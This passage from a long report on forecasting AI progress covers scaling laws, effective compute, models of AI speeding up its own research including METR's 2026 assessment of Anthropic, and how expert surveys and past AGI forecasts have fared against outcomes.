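where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. Successive models, each with ten times the compute of the last, might then score 0.4%, 6%, 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. Someone who stopped testing after the first model would have little idea of what was coming.

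Scores on some tasks stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then shoot up. Researchers call these *emergent abilities*, and they disagree about whether the abilities themselves appear suddenly. In work that Krajewski and colleagues cite, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump. Imagine a task with 20 steps, all of which the model has to get right:

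| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Progress that looks steady when testers score each step can look like a sudden jump when they score only the final result. In 2024 Du and colleagues argued that some jumps are real and happen when the loss falls below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* supports a position in between, because better scoring rules make progress smoother but don't remove all the irregularities. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls before it improves.

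A jump in scores can still matter for safety even if the scoring rule caused it. An attacker who has to complete 20 steps gets nothing for completing 19, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. But the score for each step can give an earlier warning, because a small improvement in the success rate on each step, from 90% to 95%, roughly triples the chance of completing the attack.

### Tests on unseen models

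Krajewski and colleagues tested their formula on models they had trained, with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to the smaller models and predicted how larger ones, with up to 6.7 times the compute, would score on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on simple science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting the loss first and then the score adds the errors of both steps.

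They also extended the formula to inference compute by predicting how often a model solves a coding problem within a given number of tries. The average error on held-out results was 2.8 points. In a separate test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), such predictions were reliable with up to 100 tries per problem if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With 10,000 tries, it needed about a thirtieth.

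Models from different companies are harder to predict because their training methods differ. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used 38 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted them by release date, fitted each forecasting method to the earlier ones, and predicted how the best of the later ones would score on six benchmarks. Some methods went straight from compute or release date to the score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between two models' answers, or PC-1, a summary of results on many benchmarks. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points, were:

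| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used release date instead of compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works well because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. Few models were at the frontier, so small differences in the table mean little. But even the best error is about four times the error Krajewski and colleagues got with their own models, which shared a training recipe.

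Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how well the best models perform at each level of pretraining compute. Using models from one period, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so better methods were raising the score achievable with a given amount of compute.

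This test was easier than it sounds because the periods after the first were only three months long, and Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at levels of compute they had already seen. A flat line that ignored compute missed the 98% target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The test supports using compute to estimate what a model of familiar size can do, but it provides little evidence about models ten times larger.

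### Effective compute

If a new method gets the same performance from half the compute, a forecaster can treat it as a doubling of compute. *Effective compute* combines all three sources of growth by multiplication:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) compile growth rates for computing power and algorithms. The cost of the compute used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Training compute itself has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, so cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1.4 a year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold growth in compute a year. Multiplying the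 three factors (2.8, 1.4 and 2.8) gives about 11-fold growth in effective compute every year.

Algorithmic efficiency is by far the most uncertain of the three. Ho and colleagues estimated it from their capability index. To measure how much compute alone improves capability, they compared models within each of Meta's Llama families, which share a recipe and differ only in compute. They subtracted this effect from the progress of frontier models and attributed the rest to algorithms. Capability at a fixed level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year, and each unit increase in ln(compute) raised capability by 0.168 units. The efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

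This depends heavily on the choice of family. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold gain and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain at all to 50-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, these estimates imply very different rates of progress:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | 4-fold | 20 months |
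| 2.8-fold (2012 to 2023) | 11-fold | 11 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 24-fold | 9 months |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 200-fold | 5 months |

Multiplication is also valid only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check this. The rate of improvement is not fixed either, since AI systems that help with research could speed it up.

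### How far growth can run

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that compute and data can probably keep growing at current rates until 2030. A company could then train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. They rely on a 2024 estimate, which doesn't account for data centres that companies have since built or cancelled.

Electricity is likely to be the first limit on scaling up training, at around 2030. The power needed to train a frontier model has grown 2.3-fold a year, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by 28. Companies would have to get this electricity in countries where demand for it had been flat for decades. Other limits, such as the supply of chips, could take effect at about the same time or later.

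Money may run out sooner if the models earn too little. If the cost of a training run grows 2.8-fold a year, a cost of $1 billion in 2026 would rise to about $61 billion in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues point out that investors will pay for this only if larger models bring in enough revenue.

Data is less clearly a limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10,000 times the compute needs 100 times the tokens. Hobbs and colleagues expect data sets to keep growing, partly because models can generate and check their own training data. But Hoffmann and colleagues found their results consistent across data sets only for models trained once on each piece of text. If companies have to repeat their data, the formula will overestimate how much extra compute improves a model.

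Reinforcement learning compute can grow faster than total compute only for a limited time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A company starting from that share can increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matches pretraining. After that, it can't keep growing tenfold with each new model unless total compute does too. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth to slow for this reason by 2026. A forecaster who fits a trend to the years when reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining and extends it to 2030 could therefore project too much progress.

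AI would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 a year. But companies may need growing amounts of compute to find and test those algorithms, in which case algorithmic progress would slow too.

### What the inputs miss

The method requires compute figures that companies mostly no longer publish, which was one of the problems Costa faced. Pimpale and colleagues had to use release dates alone when they forecast the scores of future agents. Their forecast is therefore an ordinary trend line, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if spending on compute fell.

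New methods, such as those behind reasoning models, can also change what AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. Ho and colleagues found that a trend fitted to data up to September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips would be sold could have made the same mistake.

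A forecast of general ability may not accurately predict a dangerous skill. Hobbs and colleagues note that gains from training models to reason seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining. Reasoning training is better suited to tasks a computer can check, such as finding a software flaw, than to tasks such as persuading an employee to hand over a password. The two skills could therefore advance at very different speeds in models with the same overall score.

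One remedy is to predict a skill from evidence about that skill. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares this approach with predicting from general loss, using the first 80,000 steps of one long training run to predict scores at step 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the prediction from general loss was off by 9 percentage points, while one from a measure based on expert solutions to the task was off by 0.3. Developers could try the same with dangerous skills by recording how each model handles expert solutions to a fixed set of attack tasks, long before it can complete those tasks alone.

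## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Trend lines and input models treat AI progress as the result of people spending money, building data centres and having ideas. That becomes less accurate as AI systems take over parts of the research. Better systems then help build their successors, so the ability forecasters are projecting starts to affect its own rate of growth, which a straight trend line doesn't account for.

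In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not reached that point, but its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

### The loop

Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort. A simple model of this needs two equations. The first gives the pace of progress:

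g = k · E^λ / A^β

A is the quality of the software, measured so that doubling A doubles the useful work the same chips can do. Its growth rate is g, the research effort is E, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If both are 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate, and quadrupling the software quality halves it.

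The second equation closes the loop:

E = H · A^θ

H is what people and hardware contribute to research effort, and θ is how strongly better software adds to it. θ is 0 if AI does no research and about 1 if AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when the software is twice as efficient.

The strength of the whole loop is L = θλ/β, and the threshold for acceleration is L = 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) gives the general rule that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

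The table shows what happens if AI does all the research, β is 0.5, the first doubling of software quality takes a year, and nobody adds chips or staff:

| Loop strength L | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 22 months | 14 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years, so the equation must stop holding before then. In the bottom row, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

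AI could still double the pace of research without runaway growth if the loop is weaker than 1, because companies do add chips and staff. If H grows steadily, progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − L) times as fast as it would be without the loop. That is 1.25 times as fast for a strength of 0.2, twice as fast for 0.5 and five times as fast for 0.8.

Estimates of the loop's actual strength differ widely. Wu's paper, which has two METR researchers among its nine authors, includes a rough calculation in which the loop is too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the terms used here, that puts its current L between 0.1 and 0.2.

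Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less sceptical. In his model, more capable AI systems can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient ones do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. For acceleration to sustain itself, each must improve fast enough, however fast the other improves. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is improving at about the minimum rate needed.

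The acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about some of the inputs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. Ho and colleagues had the same problem, with estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year.

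All these estimates also depend on what "better" means. Wu's paper separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI systems could get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. A forecaster who measured only the benchmarks would then see a strong feedback loop and greatly overestimate progress in other work.

### Steps that AI can't speed up

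Suppose that a research project spends a fifth of its time waiting for training runs, which take just as long however clever the researchers are. If AI makes everything else x times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/x)

The project goes 3.6 times as fast when x is 10 and 4.8 times as fast when x is 100. The speedup stays below 5 however large x is.

Real research is less rigid, because a good researcher can get the same answer from fewer or smaller experiments. Thinking can therefore partly replace computing power, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the extent of this substitution as the main issue in the debate over bottlenecks. If thinking and compute are close substitutes, large numbers of automated researchers could keep accelerating progress on the chips that companies already have, but if each is of little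 use without more of the other, the shortage of chips would hold them back.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would raise researchers' productivity if the rest of their work were a partial bottleneck. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the other half. In the simplest version of his model, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and everything else. Eight times the code then makes each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

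The eightfold figure is also evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's job. If every project needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output of both, even if coding took no time.

The company as a whole speeds up less than its researchers do, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

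R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute increase)^0.45

With no extra compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make the company only about 1.8 times as fast. To double its pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

Kwa acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of research. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for each task. If that applies at Anthropic, each researcher is about 2.1 times as productive and the company is 1.5 times as fast. Some of the new code is also barely useful, since people now write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's best guess is that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

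### The AI Futures Model

The best-known forecasting model that includes AI speeding up AI research comes from the AI Futures Project. Its main early milestone is the *automated coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster enters METR's time horizons, an estimate of how fast they are doubling, and the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need. Other settings control how much the doublings speed up. The model then produces a range of dates.

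In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A colleague who uses the same model with different settings moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had switched to METR's newer task set and added three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They had also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

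A rough calculation shows how much Kokotajlo's two changes matter. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, counts a year as 12 of METR's 167-hour working months, and leaves out any acceleration:

| Doubling time | Three-year horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | October 2031 | January 2031 |
| 4 months | March 2030 | September 2029 |

The shorter doubling time does most of the work. But even with both changes, the date is more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median. To get there by mid-2028, each doubling would have to take about 9% less time than the one before. (This is only approximate, because a simulation's median can differ from the date that the median inputs give.)

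Critics of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, objected to this kind of built-in acceleration. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the date on which the time horizon becomes infinite is the same whether today's best system can handle a one-second task or a one-day task. METR's measurements then have little influence on that date, which depends mostly on the percentage the forecaster chose. The current model is also highly sensitive to one such setting.

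In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model, which METR describes as forecasting when AI research and development will be almost fully automated. A simpler model has fewer settings that its author must guess. The simplified version's dates aren't directly comparable with those for the automated coder, because a company could stop needing human programmers while people still decided which experiments to run.

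The AI Futures Project also defines a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and his colleague both moved their median forecasts for this milestone forward by about a year and a half.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters who use these models mostly have to guess how much AI is helping, but METR was able to look at the evidence inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with the company's data. Anthropic gave them training and compute data, test scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

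METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index.

The data include three recent unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The blogger thezvi says they rule out a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards. The released models alone could fit that pattern. Infobae reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 before METR added its newest models.

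METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In the simple model, that would take a loop strength of 0.44, which is well above Naam's estimate but well below the level at which the loop sustains itself. The calculation assumes that the pace has settled, but METR saw signs that some growth rates were still rising.

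Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In an early 2025 METR trial cited by Kwa, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

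METR has since had trouble repeating that trial. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. This probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

METR's assessment could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's index mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on other work may have sped up less. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, includes evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

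Outsiders can do little to settle this, because Anthropic removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" to go faster. The 80% estimate is therefore harder to check than the overall rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

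METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, although AI companies give it model access and free tokens. Its conclusion also went against expectations. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### Other explanations

Some sceptics think Anthropic is making more progress because it is using more resources. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that early critics of the study included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Some critics objected to the lack of published evidence. Others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

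METR's finding about training compute covers only part of this. Companies also use compute for experiments and for running AI agents, and these uses can grow faster than final training runs. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling research compute would speed up R&D by a factor of 1.6, even if AI didn't help the researchers. That would cover most of the increase from the old rate to METR's estimate, as long as new ideas had not become harder to find.

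A new training method can have a similar effect. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. It was about as large as the recent one at Anthropic, even though AI systems could do far less research then. A doubling alone therefore does not show that AI caused it.

People also still seem to supply most of the important ideas. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the researchers to check. Its staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to model training. If having ideas is the step AI can't speed up, faster coding will bring smaller and smaller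 gains.

### What each side would have to see

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 measurements that could help separate these explanations. The measurements include the number of researchers, how the researchers spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and how much of the research budget goes on capital. Chan and colleagues recommend using them together, because none tracks automation perfectly. Companies could report the sensitive ones confidentially to governments or auditors.

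If AI is causing most of the acceleration, progress should stay fast when other inputs grow more slowly. That explanation would be wrong if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown quickly enough to explain the doubling, or if Anthropic's progress returned to its earlier pace when compute growth slowed. Anthropic could also test the explanation fairly cheaply by giving each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest. If those teams got no more done than the others, AI could hardly be the main cause.

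The stronger claim, that the loop will soon sustain itself, requires more than a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. It requires a loop strength above 1, so that each doubling of software quality comes faster than the last without extra chips or staff. A constant strength of 0.44 would only keep progress at about 1.8 times its old rate. If Anthropic's next few models come no faster than the past year's trend, despite being much better at research, that would be strong evidence against the stronger claim.

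Sceptics who argue that progress depends on growing inputs would be wrong if the pace of progress kept rising while compute and staff numbers levelled off. Those who think ideas are the bottleneck would have to change their minds if AI systems working alone repeatedly invented training methods as good as those of leading researchers.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in this. If Anthropic is back near its old rate of progress by October 2027 and hasn't slowed down deliberately, METR will have missed a bottleneck.

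## Expert judgement, and how past forecasts turned out

Every method described so far depends on choices that the data can't settle, such as which curve to fit or how strong to assume a feedback loop is. Forecasters can also ask well-informed people for a date or a probability instead of using a model. Those people may know of unpublished results, and they can weigh evidence that no formula includes. Enough forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened to give some idea of how good that judgement is.

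### Whom to ask, and how to combine the answers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey on the future of AI, questioning researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The paper did not appear in a journal until October 2025. The median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that a survey one year earlier had put the first date 13 years later and the second 48 years later. Rewording a question about the same target can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

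Answers that shift this much are a poor guide to the decade in which something will happen, let alone the year. They are also out of date, because the respondents had not yet seen reasoning models or agents that could work for hours. METR (2026), which surveyed people about how much AI tools speed up their work, thinks the worst problem with surveys is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It still uses them because they are cheap and can address some questions that no other method can.

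In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

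A panel's median forecast can hide both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally to the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts. A question's wording can also confuse the people running the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its early reports, including *Introducing LEAP*, because it had misdescribed answers to a question in which panellists predicted how the panel itself would later judge events.

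In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone who disagrees can profit by being right. Markets work less well for distant dates, since few traders want to lock up money until 2045. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus submit probabilities instead of betting money. The site combines these into a "community prediction" and scores their accuracy.

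### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose three people each give one probability to all three events on a list, and two of the events happen:

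| Forecast for every event | First event (happened) | Second event (happened) | Third event (did not happen) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who said 95% favoured the correct outcome two times out of three, but still scored worse than someone who said 50% every time. Honest forecasts also score better on average. If you believe an event is 70% likely, you can expect a better score by saying so (0.21) than by claiming to be certain (0.30).

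Squaring the errors also explains why combining forecasts helps. If two people give 20% and 80% to an event that happens, they score 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. The average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. A group's average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average. But averaging only cancels errors in opposite directions, so if everyone underestimates the speed of progress, the average forecast will also be too low.

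### The latest dates for AGI

| Who | When asked | Target | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | September 2026 | AGI as Metaculus defines it | February 2033 |

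The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the dates without that assumption are later. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Even so, superforecasters' opinion has shifted towards earlier dates since the 2022 tournament. They then gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The equivalent figure from LEAP's superforecasters is about 40% by 2047, though LEAP defines AGI differently.

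The Metaculus date comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog (2026). Metaculus has more than one AGI question, and the reader did not say which one. Its users also choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AGI soon may be overrepresented. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's AGI estimates went from about 50 years away to about five.

Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. In 2023 and 2024, the group tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, so a long run of changes in one direction may mean that people are reacting too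 slowly or following each other. They could also all have been surprised by the same few models.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts from five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years and that none was especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI in the near future.

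### Forecasts that somebody else scored

One of the first careful tests began in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best model in June 2022 to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Their forecast was too high on a test of whether image recognition survives deliberate tampering, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

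By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved, on subjects including AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups did badly on AI. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 2035, and the specialists' 2030.

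LEAP's forecasts are newer, but some of them have fared no better. The panel's median expert expected AI to take five years to reach a programming score that GPT-5.2 reached within weeks of the survey. In April 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that both groups expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

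Mathematics has produced the biggest surprises. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to AIgazine, the figure for 2030 was 20%. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

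A forecast of 20% on the 2030 question gets a Brier score of 0.64. One such result doesn't prove that 20% was unreasonable, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But the results on MATH in 2022, the IMO in 2025 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 all came sooner than most forecasters thought likely, and those forecasts came from three groups.

### Forecasters who mark their own work

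Many of the most detailed AI forecasts come from people who later grade their own predictions. They know best what they meant, but they also decide which predictions count and how to treat the vague ones.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that it "held up well", which is in effect his own verdict. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, by an outside blogger, credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing the importance of chatbots, of models that write out their reasoning step by step, and of inference compute. These were impressive predictions for 2021. But the blogger doesn't count the misses, and the story gave no probabilities for its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

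*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is easier to check because it gives many figures for specific dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, a year of events in the scenario would take 16 months.

The project thinks its early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. It had predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American ones, and the gap was about four months by one index. Its mid-2026 section was less accurate. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the story predicted. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the project wonders whether it picked the wrong survey.

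The 70% to 90% figure depends on which predictions and estimates go into it. The project dropped its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power for this update, and it didn't grade one about a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began, which made progress on that measure look especially slow. Then in November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, which thezvi puts several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

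News reports have made the project's record look worse than it is. Lifland writes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared the forecasters' old *modal* dates, the single most likely ones, with their newer medians. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the mode, so comparing the two shows a delay even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

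Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, also published a later date for a superhuman coder than his own model gave. The model behind *AI 2027* had a median of December 2028, but he said 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth, though neither date has arrived.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, publishes forecasts specific enough to check. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported in 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The record then was about five hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could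 measure it.

Her first forecast has held up better than her correction. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, which would grow to about 35 hours by the new year at the current doubling time. That is still within her January range. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks and covered only public models. Still, she seems to have revised her forecast too much in response to one startling result in February.

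In January she had also named ten tasks. Five were ones she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five were harder ones with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the position on 13 August:

| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new strategy game: not yet |
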